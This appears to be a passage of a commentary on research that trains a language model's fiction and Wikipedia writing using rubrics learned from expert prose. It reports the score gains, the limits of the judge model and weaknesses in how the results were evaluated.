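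Training data is a weaker explanation for why writing improves more slowly than mathematics. Li, Jin and colleagues argue that pre-training on everything from novice forum posts to expert prose teaches a model to continue a text at whatever quality it already has. That is probably true, but the mathematics on the internet is just as uneven, and a checker can pick out the correct solutions afterwards. Good prose isn't scarce either, as the researchers' own use of prize-winning novelists shows.

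The remaining difficulty is measuring quality, both to track progress and to set the reward. *Infinite midwit* takes the extreme position that the flaws in AI prose can't be trained away because nobody can quantify them. The learned rubrics partly answer this objection. After one round of training on them, Qwen3.5-27B's story score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, while the best of the leading models compared scored 6.8. In a blind test, the researchers preferred the trained model's continuation to the original model's in 19 of 20 cases.

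The quality of the judge limits the method. When Qwen3.5-27B itself applied the learned rubrics to stories, it rated AI text above the authors' text, while three stronger judges rated the authors' text higher. If better models are also better judges, the signal for prose could improve as models do. More capable models weren't better judges in the earlier tests on pairs of creative texts, but those judges didn't have rubrics learned from expert writing.

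The same training raised the score on Wikipedia sections only from 2.7 to 4.0. Li, Jin and colleagues attribute the small gain to a weak judge. The model also had to write about obscure subjects from a title and a heading, and a rubric can't supply facts the model never learned. Wikipedia sections contain many checkable statements but improved less than fiction did, which counts against any simple ranking of abilities by how easy they are to check.

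The 19 wins are weak evidence of how much models' fiction has improved, because the method's inventors did the judging and the comparison was with the untrained model. In a better test, trained writers would compare the new continuations with a leading model's and the authors' own, without knowing which was which.
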